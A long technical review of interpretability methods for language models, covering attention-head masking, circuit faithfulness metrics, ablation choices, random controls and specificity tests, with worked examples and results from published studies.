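The choice of benchmark matters at least as much as the choice of seed. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) looked for redundant heads in GPT-2-XL, which has 1,200 heads and 1.5 billion parameters, and asked how removing them affects the model's ability to recite its training data. They froze the weights and trained straight-through gates on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the objective

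$$\max\big(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{gated}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}} - \log r\big) + \lambda\sum_h \sigma(a_h)$$

Here $r$ is the highest acceptable ratio of the masked model's perplexity to the original's. They set $r$ to 1, so the first term penalises any increase in loss. The second term favours closing gates. They trained for 1,000 steps and kept whichever mask from those steps had the lowest loss relative to the intact model's on the same batch.

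A text counted as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. The intact model did this for 5,540 texts. The baseline for the learned mask was random masks of the same size, with results averaged over five draws.

| GPT-2-XL | Heads masked | WikiText perplexity | Memorised texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| Learned mask | 729 | 9.16 | 473 |
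| Random masks | 729 | 146.82 | 330 |

The learned mask removed 61% of the heads, improved the model's predictions on separate WikiText articles and cut the number of memorised texts by 91.5%. Random masks also stopped nearly all the recitation, but only because they ruined the model. In two Pythia models, learned masks reduced memorisation by 83% to 86% and slightly improved WikiText perplexity.

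The drop in the count of memorised texts exaggerates how much the model forgot, because a text no longer counts as memorised if even one of its 32 tokens is wrong. If every token had the same independent chance of being right, a fall in that chance from near certainty to 92.6% would produce the whole drop. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that a lower count doesn't guarantee privacy, since longer prompts or other sampling methods might still recover the texts.

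Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call the 729 heads "task-redundant", and the qualifier matters because these heads were important for reciting training data. A mask trained on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, removed a different set of 558 heads. Accuracy on LAMBADA stayed at 61%, and the number of memorised texts fell to 1,133. They scored each mask only on the benchmark it was trained on, so the heads it removed could still matter for the other benchmark or for untested tasks such as code and arithmetic.

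### When the mask itself tunes the model

Redundancy also can't explain why perplexity improved. Removing heads that contribute nothing would leave it at 10.08, but it fell to 9.16, an improvement of about 0.1 nats per token. GPT-2-XL was trained on general web pages, and some of its heads presumably support predictions that are useful there but wrong for Wikipedia articles. Closing their gates adapts the model to WikiText. Learning a mask is a mild form of fine-tuning, even though no weights change, because it sets 1,200 gates using a training signal for each.

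Han, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction*, found that masking selected heads can make a language model carry out a task without being instructed to. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AHAMask*, extended this to models that take recordings as input. One of these models, SALMONN, which has 1,600 heads, identified a speaker's gender correctly 96.8% of the time when given a recording and an instruction to do so. With the recording alone, it scored 0%, because nothing in the input specified the task. After Guo and colleagues trained a mask for this task, SALMONN scored 98.1% without any instruction. Random masks of the same size scored 0%.

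A trained mask can even work better than the instruction. When instructed to judge whether two recordings were of the same speaker, Qwen2Audio-Base was right 49.2% of the time, about what guessing would give. With a mask and no instruction, it was right 85.8% of the time. But Qwen2Audio-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of the model, scored 0.02% on the same test with a mask trained for the base model.

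Guo and colleagues take these results as evidence of "functional pathways" among the heads. Since the weights were frozen, the ability must already have been in the model in some form. But the intact model doesn't do the task when given the same recording without an instruction, so the mask has created behaviour as well as located it. The heads it keeps may not be the ones the model uses when it follows an instruction. The same doubt applies to causal head gating, where a head may count as interfering because it works against the task, or merely because it favours a different style of answer from the one in the dataset.

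Training the mask to match the intact model's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of to produce the right answer, partly solves this problem. Improvements on the model then count as errors, whereas a mask trained on the right answer is rewarded for them. Chen and colleagues compared the two targets on the indirect-object task, using another method for learning edge masks. The two least similar masks shared 6.4% of their edges when trained only to choose the right name, and 34% when trained to match the intact model's probabilities. The stricter target rules out many of the alternatives, but two masks that meet it can still differ in most of their edges.

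## Masking everything except a chosen set of heads

Masking most of a model's heads tests whether the remaining heads are enough to produce a behaviour. Researchers run the same test on circuits they have worked out by hand. They set $\xi_h$ to 1 for every head in the circuit $C$ and to 0 for every other head, then measure how much of the behaviour remains.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common normalised form:

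$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of performance, such as the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. $m(M)$ is its value for the intact model, $m(C)$ is its value with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value with the circuit ablated too. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the intact model, and 0 means it performs no better than the model with everything ablated.

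Wang and colleagues left out the baseline $m(\varnothing)$ when they tested their 26-head circuit for the indirect-object task. The circuit uses each head only at certain positions in the text. These make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs, and they ablated the rest. The correct name led by 3.56 logits on average in the intact model. With the circuit alone, the lead was 0.46 logits smaller, or 87% of the original. But they left every feed-forward layer running, and the model can't do the task when all the feed-forward layers after the first are ablated. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only together with the feed-forward layers.

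They replaced each masked head's output with its average over prompts with the same wording but three unrelated names. Averages over the original prompts would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the circuit's own heads are supposed to compute.

### When a circuit beats the whole model

Suppose the heads in a circuit add 4 to the right answer's lead, a head outside it subtracts 1, and the lead is 0 with everything ablated. The intact model then has a lead of 3 and the circuit a lead of 4, so

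$$f(C) = \frac{4-0}{3-0} = 1.33$$

The circuit outperforms the model because the test removed a head that worked against the answer. Adding that head to the circuit brings the score down to exactly 1.

A perfect score can also come from two omissions that cancel. If the researcher leaves out the opposing head and a head that adds 1, the circuit has a lead of 3 and a score of 1, though it lacks two heads that affect the answer.

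Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that omits the backup name movers and the two heads that lower the correct name's logit. The simpler circuit's lead differed from the intact model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Judged on faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would be the better one, even though it is known to be incomplete.

### Completeness and minimality

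Wang and colleagues added two criteria to deal with this. Write $F(S)$ for average performance when only the components in $S$ are running. A circuit is *complete* if it stays similar to the model when the same parts are removed from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the difference

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small. Take the model in which either head A or head B is enough, and a proposed circuit that contains only A. It is perfectly faithful. But if $K$ is A itself, the circuit is left with nothing and scores 0, while the model still has B and scores 1. The difference of 1 shows that the circuit is missing something.

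A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, gave small differences. A greedy search, which built up $K$ one component at a time to maximize the difference, found subsets with differences of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the intact model's lead. By this strictest version of their test, the circuit is incomplete. Most of the subsets the search found mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The simpler circuit did much worse than the 26-head circuit on random subsets and whole classes, but about as badly in the greedy search.

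A circuit is *minimal* if it contains no idle parts. For every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other circuit components for which

$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

is large. The freedom to choose $K$ protects redundant heads: if either A or B is enough and the circuit contains both, A passes when $K$ is B. Every component of the indirect-object circuit passed, although for some of them the change was only about 1% of the original lead.

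### Replacing hundreds of outputs at once

A poor replacement value matters much more in this test than when a researcher masks one head. Suppose each replacement adds an error of length 1 to the residual stream. Replacing 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads then gives a total error of about $\sqrt{118} \approx 11$ if the errors point in unrelated directions, or 118 if they all point the same way. Errors from early layers also change the inputs to the circuit's own heads, so those heads may behave differently than they do in the intact model.

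Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much published scores depend on such choices. They list six, including the replacement value, the positions to ablate, and whether to ablate whole components or only the edges between them. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made all the same choices.

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. This test is less strict than the description because it leaves connections between the circuit's heads intact, even where the circuit has no edge. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score rose from about 87% to well over 100%. Scores fell when they used values from single prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated at every position.

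The order of averaging matters. Suppose the intact model has leads of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has leads of 3 and 1.

| | Intact model | Circuit | Circuit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Second prompt | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average lead | 2.25 | 2 | 89% |

Averaging the leads first gives 89%, while averaging the two shares gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, and Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores when they averaged the shares instead. On some individual prompts, the circuit's share was tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the intact model's lead was close to zero. An average score near 100% therefore doesn't mean the circuit matches the model on a typical prompt.

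They also tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When all the model's components were ablated, accuracy was about 33% under mean ablation, as expected from guessing, but 0% under resampling, because the replacement always came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. This doesn't refute its discoverers, who only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, but it shows how far inserted information can lower a score.

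Some of these choices have a right answer, such as testing a circuit described in terms of edges by ablating edges. But Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement value partly defines the task. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Like the head that marks every prompt as Python, this edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. An earlier study had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation and then searched for it with resampling. Three search methods appeared to fail, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both steps.

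### Circuits under optimal ablation

Li and Janson learned edge masks for the indirect-object task with four kinds of replacement. At 1,000 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best one under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The 32% is the most informative figure, because their proof already implies an advantage over mean ablation and resampling, but not over counterfactual ablation.

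Li and Janson also compared circuits found by hand with learned ones. Under optimal ablation, the best learned circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the hand-made circuit's on the indirect-object task, and 42% lower on the task of completing a later year. Under the other replacements, learned circuits had losses 84–85% lower on the first task and 70–84% lower on the second, even though they were smaller than the hand-made ones. They reason that people built the hand-made circuits by studying the model carefully, so a measure under which those circuits are nearly optimal is probably better.

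This argument depends on the hand-made circuits being roughly right, and the completeness failures give some reason to doubt that. Trained constants can also replace whatever the missing components contribute equally on every prompt. I think the results support optimal ablation as a way to avoid unnecessary damage more than as a way to tell which circuit is correct.

### A circuit for learning from examples

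In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) ran the sufficiency test on a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 1,152 heads. Each prompt contained sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" for pleasant and "bar" for unpleasant, followed by a new sentence for the model to label. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label.

Researchers started with 67 heads that earlier experiments had linked to the task. They kept these heads and the late feed-forward layers intact, and replaced the other heads' outputs at the final position only. All heads worked normally at earlier positions, where the model links each label to its sentence, so the test covers only how the model retrieves the answer from those positions.

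Replacing the other heads' outputs with their averages over natural text left none of the margin with the 67 heads kept. On one set of labels, the margin fell from 1.13 nats to −0.79. But keeping a random set of the same size gave −0.83 and keeping no heads gave −0.82, so the test couldn't distinguish a good circuit from none. These averages were 2.5 times as far from the heads' real outputs as averages over the task's own prompts were, and the test inserted about a thousand of them.

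Gao and Gao then used replacements from prompts with the same pair of labels. They also added 12 heads that they found by ablating further heads one at a time, bringing the total to 79. The table gives the margins in nats with replacements from another such prompt.

| Heads kept at the final position | Rare-word labels (such as "zorp") | Symbol labels (such as "foo") |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.14 | 0.55 |
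| 79 selected | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random set of about the same size | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| 189 selected | 2.40 | 1.44 |

Gao and Gao summarise the result for 79 heads as about 60% of the margin. The raw shares in the table are 59% and 49%, and the normalised formula gives 0.51 and 0.59. By both measures, the selected heads clearly outperform random ones.

The set of 189 includes 110 more heads, which Gao and Gao found on prompts whose labels were real words such as "animal". The set produces more than twice the intact model's margin. They call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining heads there no longer lowers the margin. This is a weaker condition than Wang and colleagues' completeness. The normalised score is about 2.3 for both kinds of label, so the circuit is sufficient for the task but doesn't reproduce the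 model's behaviour closely. On balance, the heads left out of the circuit reduce the margin, so an account of how the model arrives at a margin of 1.14 would have to include them.

Gao and Gao also report a mistake that shows how sensitive the test is to the choice of replacement. At first they took each replacement from the next prompt in their file. For the symbol labels, that prompt had the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so the replacement carried helpful information about the answer. The 79 heads then appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats, but with properly matched prompts they fell short of it by 0.28 nats.

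### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether it chooses well. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had an advantage from keeping more of the model, and gave each circuit two scores:

- $F$ is faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, measured by how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the intact model's.
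- $Q$ is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model on 100 other prompts, always under resampling. For the task with years, they instead counted any later year as correct.

The first circuits were made by swapping some components of a known circuit for others, without any search. A pair of these circuits counts as misranked if one has the higher $F$ and the other has the higher $Q$. Under resampling, 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs were misranked on four tasks in ordinary language models. On the task with years, computing $F$ with zero ablation instead raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%.

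They then compared circuits from four automatic search methods. ACDC removes edges one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effects of edges from gradients, and Edge-SP learns a mask. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked two circuits found by the same method on the four language-model tasks.

| Search method | $F$ under resampling | $F$ under mean ablation | $F$ under zero ablation | Average loss in $Q$ under resampling (points) |
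|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 |

The losses in the last column make the rates under resampling less worrying. With 100 test prompts, a loss of one point is one prompt, so many of these pairs are nearly tied and sampling noise could decide which circuit counts as better. Noise is less likely to explain the larger losses, such as those among the Edge-SP pairs that zero ablation misranked, where the circuit with the higher faithfulness was worse by 11.75 points on average.

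Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion, in which the retained components receive altered inputs and this disrupts some circuits more than others. To test this, they took 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded edges. In 96 cases, they found edges whose restoration reversed the ranking on both sets. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of edges was enough.

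This is good evidence that the altered inputs can determine which circuit ranks higher. It would be stronger if the study also reported how often the same procedure overturns correct rankings, since each pair had up to 50 attempts. A more basic limitation is that $Q$ also comes from an ablated model. The study shows that two reasonable scores often disagree, but a higher $Q$ doesn't prove that a circuit is closer to what the intact model does.

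### One faithful circuit, several mechanisms

A high score also doesn't show that the circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one circuit that does addition and another that recalls which object is in which box. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. The box circuit scored 0.60 on the box task and 0.12 on addition. They then ran the search on an equal mixture of both tasks and found a single circuit of the same size that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all its edges were also in one or both of the separate circuits.

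The circuit may not be specific to its task either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the effect of ablating a task's own circuit with that of ablating circuits for five other tasks. When circuits were made of heads and whole feed-forward layers, ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits, depending on the search method. The circuits for different tasks shared most of their components, mainly feed-forward layers.

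### Letting an adversary choose what to ablate

The most serious objection to the sufficiency test is that a search over many masks can find circuits that pass only because the effects of the removed heads cancel out. Suppose head A adds 1 to the right answer's lead, B adds 2 and D subtracts 2. The intact model has a lead of 1. A circuit that contains only A also has a lead of 1, so it gets a perfect score. B and D each affect the answer more than A does, but the test misses them because it removes them together. A model with hundreds of heads has many such combinations, and a search for small, high-scoring circuits will tend to find them. The resulting set may be "sufficient" but reflect little of how the intact model gets its answer.

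One proposed remedy is to let an adversary decide which of the excluded heads to ablate. The circuit's own heads stay on, and the adversary looks for the mask over the others that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_\xi(x),\, M(x)\big) \qquad \text{with } \xi_h = 1 \text{ for all } h \in C$$

The other gates can take any value from 0 to 1, and gradient ascent finds damaging settings. A circuit passes if even the worst mask leaves the output nearly unchanged. In the example, the adversary would ablate B and leave D on. The lead would fall to −1 and the model would give the wrong answer. With 118 heads outside the circuit, there are about $3 \times 10^{35}$ ways to switch them on or off, and the ordinary test checks only the case where all of them are off.

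An adversary that could choose a new mask for each input would make the test too strict. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant heads each add 0.02 to the lead or subtract 0.02 from it at random on every input. Their contributions nearly cancel, but the adversary could remove the roughly 500 that raised the lead and lower it by about 10. If it has to use the same mask for a whole batch of inputs, it can't exploit noise that changes from one input to the next.

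*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses such an adversary during training to split the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into pieces. In the attention layers, these pieces typically span several heads, so whole heads may be the wrong units for a circuit. Gao and Gao's 189 heads would probably fail an adversarial test, since switching off the heads outside the circuit that lower the margin already more than doubles it.

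The adversary still can't detect a missing backup. If either A or B is enough and the circuit contains only A, changing B makes no difference while A stays on. Finding B requires removing part of the circuit, as in Wang and colleagues' completeness test. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) uses a simple version of this test for pieces of weight matrices. It ablates one piece at a time in the circuit alone and in the full model, and looks for pieces whose removal does much more damage in the circuit than in the full model, because the full model may contain a copy that the circuit lacks. In a toy model with built-in redundancy, the test showed that the decomposition had missed many attention pieces.

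## Checking that a performance drop means what it seems to

Suppose a researcher masks five heads correctly, with a sensible replacement value, and the score falls. The fall could still come from luck in choosing those heads, or from damage that masking almost any five heads would cause. If the score doesn't fall, the measure may be unable to detect the damage. And heads that the task needs may still not be the ones that perform it. There is a check for each of these errors, and most of the checks require little computation.

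### Accuracy at its floor and ceiling

Accuracy records only whether the right answer comes first. If masking a head lowers the right answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.60, that answer still comes first and accuracy doesn't change. The log-probability, however, falls by

$$\log 0.99 - \log 0.60 \approx 0.50 \text{ nats}$$

At the other extreme, a model that gets every question wrong has no accuracy left to lose, whatever the researcher masks.

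Huang found that GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of 200 copying prompts correctly but none of 200 additions of numbers from 1 to 20, so its accuracy was near the upper limit on copying and at the lower limit on arithmetic. The average log-probability of the right answer was −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic, so this measure could still fall on both tasks. The copying figure corresponds to a probability of about 44%, which means the model was far from certain even though it was nearly always right. Accuracy alone doesn't show that uncertainty.

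A model that loses the ability a task tests will often still score above zero. One task in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* is to evaluate expressions such as "true and (false or true)", and the weakest of the five models was right 57% of the time. Always answering "true" might score around 50%, so losing the ability to evaluate expressions might lower this model's accuracy by only about 7 points. Ablating the circuit for this task did little more damage than ablating random components, but for this model that is weak evidence that the circuit doesn't matter, because its accuracy had little room to fall.

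Thresholds can also distort rankings of heads. When several heads contribute to an answer, measuring accuracy can attribute the whole effect to one of them because removing it happens to change the answer, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. Probabilities have a milder version of this problem. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

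In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda copied the outputs of feed-forward layers between runs of GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts about a subject. When they corrupted the input with noise, which of the subject's tokens seemed to matter more depended on how they measured the effects. The effects at the last token were 1.74 times as large as those at the middle tokens when measured in probability, but 0.77 times as large when measured in logit differences.

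Log-probability also has weaknesses. It barely changes while the model is nearly certain, and it falls both when the model confuses John with Mary and when it stops expecting a name at all. Of these two failures, the difference between the names' logits responds only to the confusion, but it also shrinks when general damage makes all answers more alike. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend computing several measures from the same runs, which takes almost no extra time.

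### Choosing and testing heads on separate data

Every measured effect is the true effect plus some noise from the choice of test texts. The heads with the largest measured effects tend to be ones with positive noise. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect, and independent, normally distributed noise gave each measurement a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, the five highest measurements would still average about 0.11 nats, but the same five heads would average about zero on new texts.

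Double dipping is statisticians' term for using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the problem, quotes a warning about it from 1949. Fixing a selection rule in advance, such as "take the top five heads", doesn't help. As *The random analyst* (2026) points out, what the rule selects still depends on the data. Measuring the effect on independent data helps, because the chance fluctuations that determined the choice don't affect the new measurement.

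Huang split the 200 copying prompts in half before measuring any head. On the first half, the largest effects came from heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1 and head 0 in layer 11. On the second half, masking these heads one at a time lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.353 to 0.474.

The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves of the prompts had a correlation of 0.974, so chance had little effect on which heads ranked highest. But both halves use the same sentence pattern, so the agreement shows only that the effects carry over to new words. Huang also tried only one split.

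### Comparing with random heads

Removing a large group of heads usually lowers performance somewhat, whichever heads they are. Pinier and colleagues tested models on abstract sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. They ranked the heads in Llama-3.1-70B by how closely their attention followed a "novelty" pattern, which favours the symbol that occurs only once. Removing the top 800 of the 5,120 heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%.

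Removing 800 random heads typically lowered accuracy further, to below 50%, so the model depended less on the novelty heads than on ordinary ones. Without this comparison, the drop from removing the novelty heads would look like evidence that the model uses them for the task. The random groups matched the novelty heads only in number, so some of the difference in accuracy could come from which layers the heads were in.

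Huang used two kinds of matched control, with 1,000 sets of each. One kind consisted of five heads drawn at random from all 144, with an average effect of 0.029 nats. The other replaced each selected head with an unselected head from the same layer, and these averaged 0.051 nats. Matching by layer matters here because three of the five selected heads are in the first layer, where a head's output can affect every later layer. None of the 2,000 control sets reached 0.412. With $k$ of $B$ control sets scoring at least as high as the selected heads, the p-value is

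$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1} = \frac{0+1}{1000+1} \approx 0.001$$

for each kind of control, the lowest value that 1,000 sets can give.

Each of Huang's figures is an average of five single-head effects, for the selected heads and the controls alike, so the controls took no additional runs. The figures show that the selected heads matter more than usual when each is masked alone. Because Huang never masked five heads together, they don't show the effect of removing all five at once. To test the selected heads as a group, a researcher would have to mask all five together and do the same for each control set.

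#### How many controls are enough?

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) compares 12 ways of finding heads that attend to the relevant part of an image. Kadir and Sonntag tested 100 heads from each method in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. To see whether the model needed these heads, they blocked the heads' attention to the image, which is a narrower intervention than masking the heads' whole output.

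They began with 20 layer-matched control sets per method. The lowest possible p-value was therefore 1/21, or about 0.048, which is too high to stay below 0.05 after correction for 12 comparisons. For each of the two most promising methods, they drew 250 sets instead. Blocking the selected heads had a larger effect than blocking any of the control sets, which gave a corrected p-value of 0.048, the lowest that 250 controls allow. Blocking the selected heads lowered the right answer's probability by 0.116 and 0.126, compared with almost zero for the controls, a gap of 17 to 19 standard deviations.

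The controls varied far more when Kadir and Sonntag forced heads to attend to a chosen region and measured how much this steered the answer. Individual layer-matched sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and no selected set did better than its controls. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, found a similar spread when steering models that take audio. The accuracies of five layer-matched draws spanned 64.2 percentage points in one model and 2.5 in another. Masking may produce less variation than steering, but measuring that variation takes more than one random draw.

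A control can also give researchers a reason not to make a claim. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) ablates heads to make models less easily misled by words in an image. In one test with 3,166 questions, ablating the selected heads instead of random heads from the same layers changed the number of correct answers by between −5 and +1 on the easy and medium versions. On the hard version, ablating the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers. The paper therefore doesn't claim that its selection was better than random in these models, and notes that it drew only one random set for each version.

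### Damage to one task or to all of them

Masking a set of heads can lower performance more than every random control does, even if those heads have no particular connection with the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks it studied. One mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to relevant words whatever the task. Masking such heads could hurt performance on almost any task.

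To separate general from specific damage, a researcher also has to measure the same heads on other tasks. Huang subtracted one effect from the other:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta_{\text{copying}} - \Delta_{\text{arithmetic}}$$

Masking the five selected heads lowered the log-probability on arithmetic by about 0.273 nats, two-thirds of the drop on copying, which left a specificity of 0.139 nats. Random sets had an average specificity of 0.011 nats, but they varied enough that the p-value was 0.078. Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 examples per task, having committed to report the result either way. The effect on copying again exceeded both kinds of control, but specificity fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

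In DistilGPT2, the same procedure found five heads with a specificity of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001), so the method can find specific heads even though it didn't in GPT-2. The GPT-2 result still doesn't prove that GPT-2's five heads are general.

Arithmetic was a poor comparison task because GPT-2 small can't do it. Log-probability can still fall when accuracy is already too low to drop further, but a drop from −7.44 nats might mean only that the model assigns less probability to numbers in general. A task the model does well would show more clearly whether masking these heads disrupts other abilities.

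Kadir and Sonntag had a related difficulty. They subtracted the effect of the same intervention on a photo that matched none of the possible answers, but that effect was close to zero, presumably because the model could only guess, so the subtraction corrected for very little. They also tested sets that should cause general damage, such as whole layers and groups of 400 random heads. These scored at most 0.025, against about 0.125 for the heads found by the best method.

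Quirke used a stricter calculation, subtracting the largest effect on any other type of problem instead of the effect on one comparison task. For the five heads selected for clock times in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this gives 1.875 − 0.486 = 1.389 nats. For five heads selected for arithmetic in a Mistral model, the damage was 0.951 nats on arithmetic and 0.953 on another type. Someone who tested only arithmetic could have reported a large effect and missed the nearly equal damage to the other type.

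Whether a head seems specific to one task can also depend on how performance is measured. Masking Qwen's leading arithmetic head lowered the log-probability by 0.258 nats on arithmetic and by at most 0.088 on other types of problem. When Quirke had the model write out its answers instead, exact matches fell by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10.0 on other types, mostly clock times.

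Ablating a circuit can damage other tasks even when the components they share are left intact. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also ablated only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. For most tasks, this damaged other tasks at least as much as the intended one. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%. Bair and colleagues found five mathematics heads whose removal hardly affected general tests, but only after filtering out heads that mattered for nearly everything. So specific heads exist, but a search for the most damaging heads will often return general ones.

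### A needed head may only supply an input

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words by raising the logit of "Prize". Masking the head stops the model from producing "Prize", even though the head only copies whatever word came before and has no information about prizes. If the comparison tasks happened not to need the previous word, this head would pass every check described so far.

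Pinier and colleagues found a possible case of this in Llama-3.1-70B. They studied 130 heads that attend to repeated symbols, which lie in much the same layers as heads whose outputs reflect the abstract pattern of a sequence. Removing the 130 heads lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%, but a classifier that read the outputs of later heads still identified the pattern on every trial. This suggests that the model can work out the pattern without the repetition heads, although the overlap in layers might lead one to expect otherwise.

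As controls, Pinier and colleagues used random sets of only 25 heads, so that the damage would be about the same. The classifier was right on every trial with these too. A more sensitive measure of the pattern information fell slightly when the random sets were off and rose slightly when the repetition heads were off. The repetition heads therefore contribute to the task but aren't necessary for the pattern information in later heads. However, the classifier might pick up traces of the pattern that the model doesn't use.

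### Necessity, readable information, repair and transfer

Quirke asked what evidence would show that a head carries a particular computation from one prompt to another. The study separates four findings:

1. Necessity: masking the head does more damage to one type of problem than to others.
2. Readable information: a simple classifier can tell from the head's output what type of problem the prompt contains or which operation it requires.
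3. Repair: after masking, putting the head's normal output back into the same prompt undoes the damage.
4. Transfer: copying the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the first operation instead.

Quirke tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a further comparison. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and problem type, masking the five selected heads clearly hurt performance most on the intended type.

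Classifiers that read the selected heads' outputs identified the problem type with 76% to 93% accuracy. But random heads from the same layers separated the types at least as well. Information that a classifier can read is therefore common in these models, and finding it in a head doesn't show that the head matters.

Restoring a masked head's output at selected positions shows when the model needs that head. For Qwen's leading arithmetic head, restoring the output at the prompt positions repaired 2% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired all of it. For the leading clock-time head, the prompt positions accounted for 82% of the repair and the answer positions for 6%. This made the clock-time head a much better candidate for carrying the instruction to add or subtract.

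Even so, the transfer counted as a failure, because a control copy between prompts that required the same operation had a larger effect. Copying all five clock-time heads also had a smaller effect than the control, raising the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.328 nats, compared with 1.600 for the control. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely.

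Other heads that passed the repair test had almost no effect in the new prompt, or moved the answer in the wrong direction:

| Model and problem type | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in log-probability of the first prompt's answer after copying (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, properties of digits | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 95% | −0.210 |
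| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 |

#### Would the test detect a successful transfer?

A failed transfer could also mean that the test wasn't sensitive enough, so Quirke tried it on signals that should have an effect. One was a function vector, an average internal state that represents a task the model has inferred from examples. Adding it in Qwen raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task.

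Quirke also trained a tiny transformer to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, a similar intervention overrode the instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best control. The other two runs were uninformative because they didn't develop a compact signal to transfer.

The test can therefore detect some signals, but Quirke found no head in a large model whose output overrides an explicit instruction, which is the kind of positive example that matters most. Without one, the cases with almost no effect are hard to interpret. The clock-time case is more informative because the copy had a large effect and the control had a larger one.

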